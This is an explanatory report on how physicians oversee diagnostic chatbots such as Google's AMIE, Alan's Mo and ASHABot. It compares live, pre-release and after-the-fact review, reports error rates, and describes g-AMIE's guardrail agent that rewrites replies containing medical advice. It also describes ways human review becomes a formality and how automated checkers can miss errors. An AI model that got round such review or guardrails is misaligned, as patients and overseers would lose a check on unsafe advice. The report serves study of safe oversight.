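# Physician oversight of conversational diagnostic AI: who reviews the model's output, and what makes the review effective

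## What does it mean for a physician to oversee a diagnostic chatbot?

Conversational diagnostic AI is software that interviews a patient by text or speech and proposes what may be wrong and what to do next. Current systems run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Physician oversight means that a licensed doctor checks the interview or the resulting proposal and has the authority to change or stop it. The term covers both a doctor who follows every message as it appears and one who signs a stack of finished notes at the end of the day.

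### The diagnostic conversation

A consultation usually begins with the history, which covers the patient's symptoms, when they started, what makes them worse, past illnesses, medicines, allergies and illness in the family. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a belief that in some settings history-taking alone yields 60–80% of diagnoses. The clinician uses the history to build a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. These two steps overlap because primary care physicians learn to use each question to test a hypothesis, as *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) notes. The last step is the management plan, which covers tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.

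A language model holds such a conversation one message at a time, generating each reply from the whole exchange so far and its developers' written instructions. Developers can add structure to this process. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's research system AMIE that takes the patient's history but leaves the diagnosis for a physician to deliver. The model first takes a broad history, updating a summary of the patient before every reply. Once it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or the conversation reaches a length limit, it asks questions that help distinguish between the possible conditions. It finishes by showing the patient its summary and asking for corrections.

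A separate component then writes a SOAP note, a standard four-part clinical note: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what someone has measured or observed), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. A physician reviews this note along with a proposed message to the patient. The note's objective part often contains little, because a chatbot cannot listen to a chest or press on an abdomen, and neither can a physician who reads its notes later.

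Google's researchers test these systems with an examination borrowed from medical schools, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). According to the review *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training*, Harden and colleagues introduced it in the 1970s because traditional clinical examinations relied too heavily on the examiner's subjective judgement. Candidates rotate through a circuit of stations, and at many of them an actor trained to present the same illness to every candidate plays the patient. Each station lasts about 5 to 15 minutes, and an examiner scores the candidate with a checklist or an overall rating, as *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* explains. In the chatbot version, used in AMIE's first trial, the actor types to either the model or a physician without knowing which. The cases are written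 in advance, so the right answer is known, which is rarely true in a clinic. However, the actors are not ill, so their condition cannot worsen while they wait for a reply.

### Why a physician is involved at all

Regulators around the world reserve diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals, and the rules apply to advice about a particular person. Vedadi and colleagues call this individualized medical advice and define it in two parts. One is a diagnosis the clinician reaches by interpreting the patient's own symptoms, history or test results. The other is a recommendation that fits the patient's needs, whether for a drug, a test, a referral or a change in habits. Telling a woman with a fever that she probably has a kidney infection is a diagnosis, while an article explaining that kidney infections cause fever is general information. The distinction is less clear in real conversations,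 and Stutz and Harris acknowledge that raters in earlier studies disagreed significantly about whether a given remark was individualized advice.

The model also makes mistakes. In the 60 scripted cases that Vedadi and colleagues used, g-AMIE ranked the correct condition first 81.7% of the time and included it in its list of possible diagnoses 91.7% of the time, so it missed the condition in about one case in twelve. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced, and newer models may well do better. Physicians make mistakes too, and whether they can improve on a model that errs less often than they do is a harder question than the licensing rules suggest.

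Oversight is also needed so that someone answers for the result. A physician can be sued for malpractice and, unlike a program, has a licence to lose. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, but argues that this recommendation shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

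### How physicians already supervise people

Google's researchers based their approach to oversight on ordinary practice, in which physicians oversee nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and, in many places, prescribe), physician assistants (clinicians with shorter medical training than doctors) and residents (doctors still training in a specialty). In the United States this oversight takes three broad forms.

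The loosest arrangement is independent practice. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Practice Environment* (2026) uses "full practice" for states where nurse practitioners evaluate, diagnose, treat and prescribe under the authority of the state nursing board alone. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) counts 27 such states plus Washington, D.C.

A second form is the collaborative agreement, a written contract between the clinician and a physician. Twelve states fall into the association's "reduced practice" group, where the law requires such an agreement for a nurse practitioner's whole career or limits the practice in some other way. NYSED's *Collaborative practice with physicians*, a page from New York's education department, lists what a contract of this kind covers: referral and consultation, cover for emergency absences, the physician's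 review of patient records, and what happens when the two disagree. If the agreement does not settle that last point, the physician's diagnosis or treatment prevails. (Becker's now puts New York in the full-practice group, so the clauses serve here only as an illustration.)

Supervision is the tightest form of oversight. Eleven states require supervision, delegation or team management by another clinician throughout a nurse practitioner's career. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, where state law makes a physician the supervisor, the physician keeps ultimate responsibility for the care and the other clinician does only what the physician has specifically authorised. The academy also expects the physician to keep reviewing the clinician's work and records, and to be reachable in person or electronically whenever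 the clinician is seeing patients off site. For physician assistants, supervision traditionally meant co-signatures, chart review and a doctor on the premises, according to Furci's *Physician assistants move from supervision to collaboration*.

Residents work under the most exact supervision rules. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026), the accreditation standard for US residency programmes, defines three levels. Under direct supervision, the physician is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or follows it live by video or a similar link. Under indirect supervision, the physician is not watching but is immediately available. Under "oversight", the physician reviews the encounter and gives feedback after the resident has delivered the care. First-year residents must start under direct supervision, and the programme gives each of them more independence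 as their abilities allow.

These terms have different meanings in different settings. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, also uses "direct supervision", but before the pandemic it required only that the physician be somewhere in the office suite and immediately available. Venable (2026), a law firm, reports that permanent changes to the definition took effect in January 2026, building on looser pandemic rules. "Oversight" is even more confusing. For a resident it means review after the patient has received care, while "asynchronous oversight" in Google's papers means that the patient receives no diagnosis or plan until a physician has approved it. "Live supervision", "review before release" and "review after the fact" are clearer terms.

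State laws increasingly specify how much experience a human clinician needs to practice more independently. *Kansas Moves from ‘Supervision’ to ‘Collaboration and Closer to an Optimal Practice* (2026), a notice from the physician assistants' national association, AAPA, reports that Kansas changed its rules in April 2026 so that a physician assistant's relationship with a physician shifts from "supervision" to "collaboration" after 4,000 clinical hours. Maine went further and joined seven other states that have dropped the requirement for such a relationship altogether, News From The States reports. The American Medical Association, which wants physician assistants to work under a physician's direction, objected.

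Supervising a chatbot differs from supervising a nurse practitioner in one important respect, because the chatbot is not a professional who can answer for the patient's care. A nurse practitioner holds a licence, as the physician does, and New York law, for instance, makes nurse practitioners independently responsible for their own diagnoses and treatments.

### The four choices

Vedadi and colleagues found no standard protocol for supervising people that they could apply to a machine. Supervision methods differ by state, role, workflow and personal habit. Anyone setting up oversight of a chatbot therefore has to decide who reviews its output, when, what the reviewer sees and what the reviewer may do. In *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, Liu and Liu (2026) ask institutions to specify much the same things, along with how the reviewer documents the check.

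The choice of reviewer depends partly on competence. The family physicians' academy advises geriatricians against supervising someone who mainly treats children, and the same reasoning applies to a geriatrician who approves a chatbot's paediatric drafts. The physician can review the chatbot's output during the conversation, after it but before the patient receives an answer, or after the answer has gone out.

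The reviewer may see the full transcript, a summary, or only the finished draft. A physician who sees only a summary relies on the model to have kept the important details. Vedadi and colleagues at Google built a screen that shows the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the proposed message on the right, so that the physician can check them against each other. The reviewer may be allowed to edit the text, stop the message, contact the patient directly or refuse the case. On Google's screen, the physician can edit the note and the proposed message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

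These choices constrain one another. A physician supervising live has no finished draft to work from, because the model hasn't written it yet. A physician who reviews after the fact can correct mistakes but can't prevent them.

### One wrong draft at three different times

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman tells a diagnostic chatbot that she has had a fever and pain in her side for two days, and mentions in passing that she has vomited everything since lunch, including water. The model correctly identifies a kidney infection, but it proposes antibiotic tablets and a visit to her doctor in three days. This plan is wrong because she cannot keep tablets down and may need hospital treatment. Vedadi and colleagues reproduce a note from their study with a similar omission, in which g-AMIE did not mention that the patient might need to be admitted. Their scoring scheme treats this as short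 of the expected standard of care.

Under live supervision, a clinician sees the remark about vomiting as the patient types it. The clinician can break in, ask whether she feels confused or has stopped passing urine, and send her to hospital that night, before the wrong plan reaches her. But the clinic has to pay for a clinician's attention throughout the conversation, and the clinician has to notice one passing remark in a mostly routine exchange.

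When review comes before release, the draft waits in a queue. The physician who opens it may read the transcript, see that the patient reported vomiting, and telephone her. Or the physician may read only the note, where the model has perhaps written "some nausea", and approve the tablets. Even a physician who catches the vomiting may not open the draft until eight the next morning. By then the patient has spent the night at home without advice, unless the system has a separate rule for urgent symptoms.

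When review happens after the fact, the patient gets her answer within minutes, takes the first tablet and vomits it up. A physician who checks the conversation the next day may spot the error and call her. If the clinic checks one conversation in ten, probably nobody will look at hers. The checks can still help other patients, because the clinic can learn from a pattern of such errors that the model gives too little weight to vomiting.

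If she had not mentioned the vomiting and the model had not asked, the transcript, summary and draft would all agree, and the plan would look sensible. A reviewer could not fix the omission by editing the draft. They would have to think of the missing question and have a way to ask her, so the ability to contact the patient may matter as much as the timing of the review.

### A signature or an error filter

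Physician oversight of a diagnostic chatbot can be a formality or an error filter. As a formality, it requires only a record that a licensed clinician approved the advice. This record has some value because it gives the patient a named person to hold accountable, but it is the same whether the physician read only the note or went back to the transcript. For oversight to work as an error filter, fewer of the chatbot's wrong drafts must reach patients than would without a physician, and sound drafts must get through intact.

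Physicians' supervision of people can be a formality, even where the state requires it. JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians* reports Jennifer Perry and Chandra Speight's survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina, which requires physician supervision. Of the respondents, 45.2% said their supervising physician never reviewed their care plans or notes, and 34.8% had not been at the same site as the physician in the previous six months. The figures do not show whether patients were harmed, and the respondents have an interest in the outcome, since many nurse practitioners want the requirement removed.

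Several writers expect the same of AI. Liu and Liu warn that a "nominal human checkpoint" can satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues blame time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, in a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). The worry is older than the present systems. PSNet's *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024) describes a *JAMA* commentary that already called human vigilance an unreliable safeguard. These writers know hospitals well and give good reasons to doubt the filter, but they do not measure how well it works.

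Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, offers a more practical approach. It argues that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and has a practical way to intervene. A hospital can check for each of these conditions before it puts a physician in charge. Testing whether they are enough requires cases where someone already knows the right answer. The approval rate is not sufficient, because a physician who approves 95 of 100 drafts may have caught the only five wrong ones, or may have rejected five sound drafts and let the wrong ones through.

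## Who reviews the conversation, and when?

Developers have placed reviewers at several points between a patient's first message and treatment. In a Boston clinic, a physician watched every message as it appeared. A French health insurer gives its doctors 15 minutes to check each reply, which the patient can read in the meantime. In other services, a clinician reads the finished interview before treating the patient, or learns of the conversation only when the software has no answer. The published results mostly cover how often reviewers stepped in, with little information on the errors they missed.

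### A physician watching every message

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AMIE in the primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, from April to November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Unlike g-AMIE, this version ended the chat by telling patients which conditions might explain their complaint, worded as possibilities to discuss with the doctor.

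The clinic screened patients before they used the model. Triage staff had already decided that none needed emergency care. Each patient had a single complaint, spoke English as a primary language and had a computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. The researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Out of 1,452 urgent visits in the period, 140 patients agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished. Two of the 14 who did not finish were ineligible. One chat turned to a pregnancy and the other to a mental health problem, and neither matched the reason for the visit in the patient's chart. A service that limits its scope by the booking reason will let some such patients through, so whoever supervises the chat has to watch for them too.

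Seven board-certified internists shared the supervision. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, while the physician read along with camera and microphone off. The researchers had trained the supervisors to interrupt in four situations: an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else, significant distress over the AI conversation, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor came back on the call, debriefed the patient, addressed their concerns and corrected any errors. A different clinician always saw the patient afterward.

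A supervisor can usually recognise distress or a request to stop from the patient's own words. Potential for clinical harm is harder to spot, because the supervisor has to notice that a reply is wrong, or that AMIE has failed to ask something, while the conversation continues.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. They spoke up in a few, but these remarks did not count as stops under the study's rules. Brodeur and colleagues describe three of these cases in their preprint. In two, the supervisor added something AMIE had left out. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and the other explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE after it referred to a past operation as upcoming.

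The count rose when the study was published in a journal. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google on 8 October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the researchers flagged one hallucination (which this report calls a confabulation) and gave clinical clarification in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* gives the same numbers and describes the five as additions of missing clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", which allows for one chat having needed both. The reason for the increase is unclear, but deciding which remarks count as clarifications takes some judgement, and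 two people reading the same transcripts could easily reach different totals. The later figures are probably better to use because they come from the peer-reviewed version. By those figures, a supervisor corrected or added to about one chat in twenty.

A hundred chats without a stop are too few to rule out a rare danger, and the conditions favoured the model. Patients knew a physician was watching, which probably made them less likely to challenge AMIE with material from the internet. The clinic sent no patient in the study to emergency care, so the trial does not show how AMIE handles a patient who needs it. After 50 chats, the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. The results therefore come from two models, both of which Google has since replaced.

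#### How good the diagnoses and plans were

The analysis covers the 98 patients who also attended their appointment. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output went through each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 55 cases (56%), in its top three in 73 (75%), and in its top seven in 88 (90%). AMIE worked from typed messages alone, without an examination or the patient's records.

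A test such as a scan or a culture confirmed the reference diagnosis for 46 patients. For the other 52, a clinician presumed the diagnosis, often for a complaint that cleared up by itself. AMIE's accuracy tended to be somewhat higher for these 52 patients, although the difference was not significant. Clinicians could read AMIE's list before the visit, so some of the agreement may come from AMIE's influence on the reference diagnoses.

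A list of possible diagnoses that includes the right one 90% of the time is useful to a physician, who can narrow it down, but it can frighten a patient who reads it first. TechTarget reports that one clinician noted that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE named lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, as a possibility. The four stopping rules were designed to catch a medically defensible but frightening reply only if the patient showed significant distress during the chat.

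The researchers also compared AMIE's differential diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Eight internists, three to a case, rated both without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. Comparing the plans side by side, they judged them equal in 47 cases, preferred the clinician's in 26 and preferred AMIE's in 25. However, in separate ratings they marked four of AMIE's plans as inappropriate and two as unsafe, and none of the clinicians' plans as either.

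The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the records, and many had read AMIE's transcript as well. The researchers also cut both differentials to the same length to hide whose was whose, which usually meant shortening AMIE's. Brodeur and colleagues plausibly suggest that AMIE proposed broader and costlier work-ups because it had less information about each patient.

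More important for oversight, no patient or clinician saw AMIE's plans, which the researchers stored only for the comparison. Patients could ask AMIE about next steps to raise with their doctor, but the supervisors never had to judge a full treatment plan that a patient might act on right away. The supervisors stopped no conversations, but this is evidence only about AMIE's interviews and lists of possible diagnoses, not its treatment decisions.

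#### The clinician who was supposed to read the transcript

As a further layer of review in the study, the clinician seeing the patient was meant to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those surveys (27%) they reported not having had a chance to look at either document. The share across all 98 visits could be higher or lower.

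The obstacles to review were mundane. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also disliked getting it outside their usual preparation time because they ended up reviewing the same patient twice. When a resident saw the patient, the transcript went to the resident but not to the supervising physician. Better software could fix much of this, but more than a quarter of the clinicians' reports described a missed review even in a closely managed trial with a research team's support.

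Clinicians who read the material mostly valued it. It helped them prepare in 33 of 44 visits, and in 25 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. They called it somewhat unhelpful four times and somewhat harmful once. In interviews, they compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said that visits had shifted from collecting information to checking it. Google based its headline about better relationships between patients and physicians on this, but without a comparison group the study cannot show that relationships improved. Patients became more positive about AI after the chat, but fewer than half felt that the system was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

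Live supervision was also resource-intensive, according to Brodeur and colleagues. A physician had to attend each chat from start to finish, and older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had more medicines and past illnesses to describe. Many patients needed help with logins and screen sharing to begin. The five supervisors who gave interviews described their role as mostly observing once the chat was under way. A clinic that ran every chat like this would pay for two clinicians per patient. That is a reasonable safeguard in a first trial, but it would defeat the purpose of a service meant to ease a shortage of doctors.

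### Fifteen minutes to check each reply

Alan, a health insurer based in Paris, has offered its members a medical advice chat with physicians since 2020. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot that combines several language models. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how physicians supervise Mo. A patient who opens the chat can choose to start with Mo or wait for a physician. Once Mo starts replying, the general practitioner (GP) assigned to the conversation has 15 minutes to rate each message on a four-point scale.

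The lowest rating hides the message from the patient and obliges the GP to take over. The GP can also stop Mo at any moment, after which it never resumes, and can contact the patient directly in urgent cases. When the exchange ends, the GP reads the whole dialogue, rates it and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. This last step is compulsory. Alan's GPs have more ways to act than the Boston supervisors, whose main tools were interruption and the debrief.

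Alan introduced Mo first to its own employees, then to a small share of members under selected GPs, and finally to half of members, with all the service's GPs trained to supervise it. It then ran a three-week randomised experiment in autumn 2024. Patients opened 1,566 conversations, and Mo screened out 640 of them (41%) because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to 474 of the remaining 926 patients, and 298 completed a conversation with it.

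Patients who were offered Mo gave slightly higher ratings than those who saw only physicians for satisfaction (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5) and clarity, and similar ratings for trust and empathy. Patients rated only a fifth of eligible conversations, and those offered Mo were less likely to leave a rating, so these small differences are hard to interpret.

The GPs rated about 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively, marked 45 (3.6%) as poor and hid three. They found no inaccuracies in 95% of conversations and potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one, but classed no conversation as dangerous overall. Lizée and colleagues report that the three hidden messages did no harm. They say the interventions confirm that Mo still needs a physician, and they acknowledge that 298 conversations may be too few to reveal rare safety problems.

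These ratings have a weakness, because the GP who supervised each chat also graded it. If the GP overlooked a mistake, the results counted the message as good. The figures measure how often Alan's doctors objected to Mo, and Mo's true error rate could be higher. The Boston study partly addressed this problem by having physicians who had not supervised a given chat rate its quality afterwards. Most of the people who wrote the Mo paper also work for Alan and hold stock options in it.

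Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo as an experiment in near real-time supervision, but the response times suggest that supervision was often less immediate than that. Replies in the Mo group typically took 0.2 minutes and patients typically answered in 1.1 minutes, so a full exchange took a little over a minute. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, so a typical chat would be over in five or six minutes, well before the GP's 15-minute deadline for the first message. Many GPs presumably rated messages well before the deadline, and some patients replied slowly. But a GP who used the full 15 minutes would be checking advice that the patient had already read and perhaps acted on.

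The compulsory check-in at the end is therefore probably the stronger safeguard, because it puts a doctor in contact with every patient who finishes a chat, and the doctor can ask anything Mo did not. Lizée and colleagues measured how quickly messages came but did not report how long patients waited for the check-in, and they left the effect on physicians' workload to later research. A GP who rates every message, rereads the conversation and then writes to the patient may not save much time compared with answering the question directly.

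Therabot, a mental health chatbot, has a similar arrangement, but without a doctor's closing message to every patient. According to Brodeur and colleagues, its operators monitor all responses after they are sent and contact the patient if one was inappropriate or if there is an immediate safety concern.

### A clinician after the interview

In another common arrangement, the AI interviews the patient and a clinician then treats them. Brodeur and colleagues report that services using chatbots have largely adopted this pattern, with licensed clinicians reviewing the transcripts and patients getting prescriptions only after a physician's review. K Health, a US telehealth company, works this way in virtual urgent care. Its system combines hand-written rules with machine-learning models that choose among known options, so findings about it apply only partly to systems that generate free text.

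Zeltzer and colleagues studied K Health's system retrospectively by comparing the AI's initial recommendations with the physicians' final ones. Brodeur and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such a system could be useful in telehealth intake. Such studies use real patients and decisions, and they are easy to repeat because the service already keeps both sets of recommendations. They are less informative about review itself. If the physician's final decision matches the AI's suggestion, the physician may have reached it independently or just accepted the suggestion. Researchers can tell which happened only if the physician decides before seeing the suggestion, or if they know whether the physician looked at it. If the decision and the suggestion differ, someone else has to work out which was better.

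A randomised trial in China tested a related arrangement on a much larger scale, with 2,138 people at two centres. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a hospital specialist and wrote the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes without it. With PreA, patients also found communication easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5) and rated the physician as more attentive.

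Specialists judged PreA's reports more helpful than the control reports, but the control reports were easy to beat because they contained only the patient's age and sex. Of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful or very useful, 56 named history collection among its most valuable features.

A visit gives the reviewer more power than any approval screen, because the specialist can repeat a question, examine the patient and ignore the report. A doctor who spoke to the woman with the kidney infection would have a good chance of hearing about the vomiting. But PreA cut the average consultation by more than a quarter, and the effect on safety depends on what the specialists dropped. If they spent less time on typing and routine questions, the check stayed as strong as before. If they stopped asking about the history because the report already contained one, they lost their best chance to notice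 a mistake in it. The average length of a consultation doesn't show which happened. The Boston supervisors similarly warned that clinicians might anchor on AMIE's diagnoses, fixing on the first answer they saw.

### Nurse-midwives and software as reviewers

Physicians are scarce in many of the places where a medical chatbot would be most useful. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot built for India's community health workers that relies on reviewers other than physicians. India has nearly a million of these workers, called ASHAs, who are volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training. They send the chatbot questions over WhatsApp by text or voice, and it uses GPT-4 to answer from documents curated by doctors. Because its users are health workers rather than patients, a person with some training, though brief, receives each answer before it reaches the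 family it concerns.

Human reviewers see a question only when ASHABot replies "I don't know". The system then sends it to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs and have 18 months of training. GPT-4 extracts the relevant parts of their replies and combines them into one answer, using the majority view where they disagree. If fewer than three give a relevant reply, or the vote is tied, the question goes to more nurse-midwives. The ASHA who first asked gets the nurse-midwives' combined answer, and doctors on the research team check the resulting knowledge before it enters the collection, which protects later askers.

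An earlier version of the software, built for cataract patients in a hospital, sent every answer to an expert. Ramjee and colleagues dropped this step because nurse-midwives are already overstretched. They used a vote because a single nurse-midwife has much less training than a hospital doctor. Voting can correct one person's mistake, but not a misconception that most of the voters share.

The pilot shows which errors this kind of review can reach. Field workers from Khushi Baby, the Indian non-profit that helped build the system, asked 374 questions and judged the replies:

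| Reply | Number | Would a nurse-midwife see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | No |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | No |
| Inaccurate | 9 | No |
| "I don't know" | 75 | Yes |

All nine wrong answers and the 17 incomplete ones would have gone straight to the health worker. Most of the questions that qualified for review did so because of translation and transcription errors, such as translating "ASHA" from Hindi as "hope". Reviewers would therefore have spent much of their time on language problems and not seen the confident mistakes. The researchers traced three of the nine errors to inconsistencies in the government-approved documents, for example in dosage, and corrected these by hand. The judges were field workers, not doctors, so they may have missed other errors.

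Ramjee and colleagues then ran ASHABot for two months with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan. The ASHAs liked having somewhere private to ask basic or sensitive questions, and came to treat the bot as an authority. They trusted it partly because it admitted when it did not know something. That trust is reasonable to a degree, but it also makes them less likely to challenge a confident wrong answer. The nurse-midwives learned from answering the questions, but worried about the extra work and being held accountable for their replies.

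Software can also do the first round of checking. Hippocratic AI, a US company, uses an automated safety agent in its system Polaris, and Brodeur and colleagues note that the company's agents hand conversations off to nurses. An automated checker can read every message at little cost and without fatigue. In principle, it can also flag a confident mistake, which a rule triggered only by the model's expressed uncertainty would not catch. But it may miss the same errors as the model it checks, especially if both were trained on similar data. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks, so its experience is only indirect evidence about a system that suggests diagnoses to patients.

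Some earlier services had no reviewer. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which predates large language models, autonomously questioned patients and directed them to care. Brodeur and colleagues note that it raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm.

### The arrangements side by side

The table runs from the earliest review to the most selective.

| System | Reviewer | When | What the reviewer can do | Evidence |
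|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, Boston | Internist, then the treating clinician | During the chat, then at a visit within five days | Interrupt, debrief and correct; then a full consultation | 100 chats, no stops (Brodeur and colleagues) |
| Mo, France | GP | Within 15 minutes of each reply, and again at the end | Hide a message, stop Mo, take over, contact the patient | 298 chats, 3 of 1,265 messages hidden (Lizée and colleagues) |
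| K Health, US | Licensed clinician | After the interview, before any prescription | Change the diagnosis or treatment | Retrospective comparison of AI and physician recommendations |
| PreA, China | Hospital specialist | At the visit after the interview | Full consultation | Randomised trial with 2,138 people, shorter visits |
| Polaris, US | Automated agent, then a nurse | During the conversation | Take over the conversation (the nurse) | Non-diagnostic tasks only |
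| ASHABot, India | Nurse-midwives | Only after "I don't know" | Supply the missing answer | 9 wrong answers in 374 pilot questions, none eligible for review (Ramjee and colleagues) |

The evidence column lists different kinds of results, so ranking the systems by them is risky. Mo's GPs hid a message about once in 420, while the Boston supervisors corrected or added to about one chat in twenty. The lower rate doesn't mean Mo is safer, because reviewers will probably step in less often when it takes more work, even if the number of errors is the same. A supervisor who is about to debrief the patient anyway can easily add a small clarification, but a GP who hides a message has to take over the conversation.

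### What commercial services disclose

A company that advertises physician-reviewed AI could mean any of these arrangements. Brodeur and colleagues describe the usual commercial pattern as clinicians reviewing transcripts, which does little to narrow the possibilities. A patient or hospital would need to know at least what the reviewer sees, how long the review takes and how often it changes the advice.

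Alan's publication names the reviewers' profession and their deadline, lists what they can do, and counts the messages to which they objected. However, it covers only three weeks, and the company chose what to measure. Anyone judging the service today would want the same counts for the current version of Mo, plus a check by doctors who had not supervised the chats. K Health's comparison is useful because it shows outsiders the AI's and the physicians' recommendations side by side. It would be more useful if it also recorded whether the physician had read the AI's suggestion before deciding.

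Services could publish a figure like the one from the 16 Boston surveys. The researchers learned about the unread transcripts only because they asked the clinicians. If they had counted only the transcripts they sent out, the review would have looked complete. A commercial service can get a similar figure without a survey, because its review screen can record whether a physician opened the transcript and how long it stayed open before approval.

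## How does review before release work, step by step?

Commercial services publish little about how a draft reaches the physician who approves it. Vedadi and colleagues at Google gave a more detailed account of their system, g-AMIE, in July 2025. It uses three agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash with different instructions. A dialogue agent interviews the patient, and a guardrail agent screens the dialogue agent's replies for medical advice. After the interview, a note agent turns the conversation into a SOAP note and a message to the patient. A physician then reviews both in an interface called the clinician cockpit. Most steps build on text from the step before, so an early mistake can look well supported by the time the physician reads it.

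### The interview

After taking a broad history, the dialogue agent tests a first differential diagnosis. Before each reply, it updates a summary of the patient and a list of candidate diagnoses. The software adds both to the agent's system prompt, the instructions the model reads every time it writes. This helps the agent choose questions that distinguish between the candidates. For example, if chest pain could come from the heart or from acid reflux, it can ask whether the pain follows exertion or meals.

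The agent stops testing its diagnosis when its confidence is high or it reaches a turn limit. The patient never sees the list of candidate diagnoses and no physician is watching, so no person checks whether the agent has asked enough questions before it stops. If its confidence rises too early, the reviewing physician receives a transcript with a gap that may not be obvious.

In the concluding phase, the agent asks the patient to check its summary, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. This can bring out facts that the earlier questions missed. In one published transcript, an actor plays a 47-year-old woman with a burning pain in her stomach. After reading g-AMIE's summary, she adds that she had vomited twice the week before, which it had not asked about, and that both times the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds. Vomit like this is a sign of bleeding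 in the stomach or nearby, and it is the most urgent fact in the conversation.

### The rule against medical advice

During the interview, g-AMIE must not give individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. The team wrote this rule into the dialogue agent's prompt but did not rely on the prompt alone, because worried patients ask what is wrong with them and a model tuned to be helpful may tell them.

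The guardrail agent therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it detects advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. Vedadi and colleagues do not specify what the patient receives if the third attempt still contains advice. The guardrail agent also works from a prompt, which holds the definition and 11 labelled examples, so it is the same kind of safeguard as the instruction it backs up. Its advantage is that it has one narrow task and does not have to satisfy a patient.

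To test whether a model could do this task, the team had three medical students label 100 earlier dialogues between AMIE and patient actors. The students rated each of the 1,309 turns on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" individualized advice, and they agreed on 80% of the turns.

That figure probably understates how vague the rule is. Many turns in a medical interview are plain questions, such as when the pain started, that nobody would call advice. The disagreements must have fallen mostly on the other turns, where agreement was presumably well below 80%. The difficulty may lie near the top of the scale, where the highest point is for replies that name a diagnosis, test or treatment, and the next is for replies that probably contain advice without naming any.

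The team then averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed with each other most, on more than 90% of turns, to make the reference labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched these labels 95.96% of the time, not counting the 11 examples in its prompt. The result is encouraging but somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the reference leaves out the third student's readings and the team had tuned the prompt on the same set of dialogues. The figure also combines missed advice with false alarms, which lead only to a needless rewrite. The dialogues averaged 13 turns, so with an error rate of 4% per turn, about four conversations in ten would contain at least one error if the errors fell at random.

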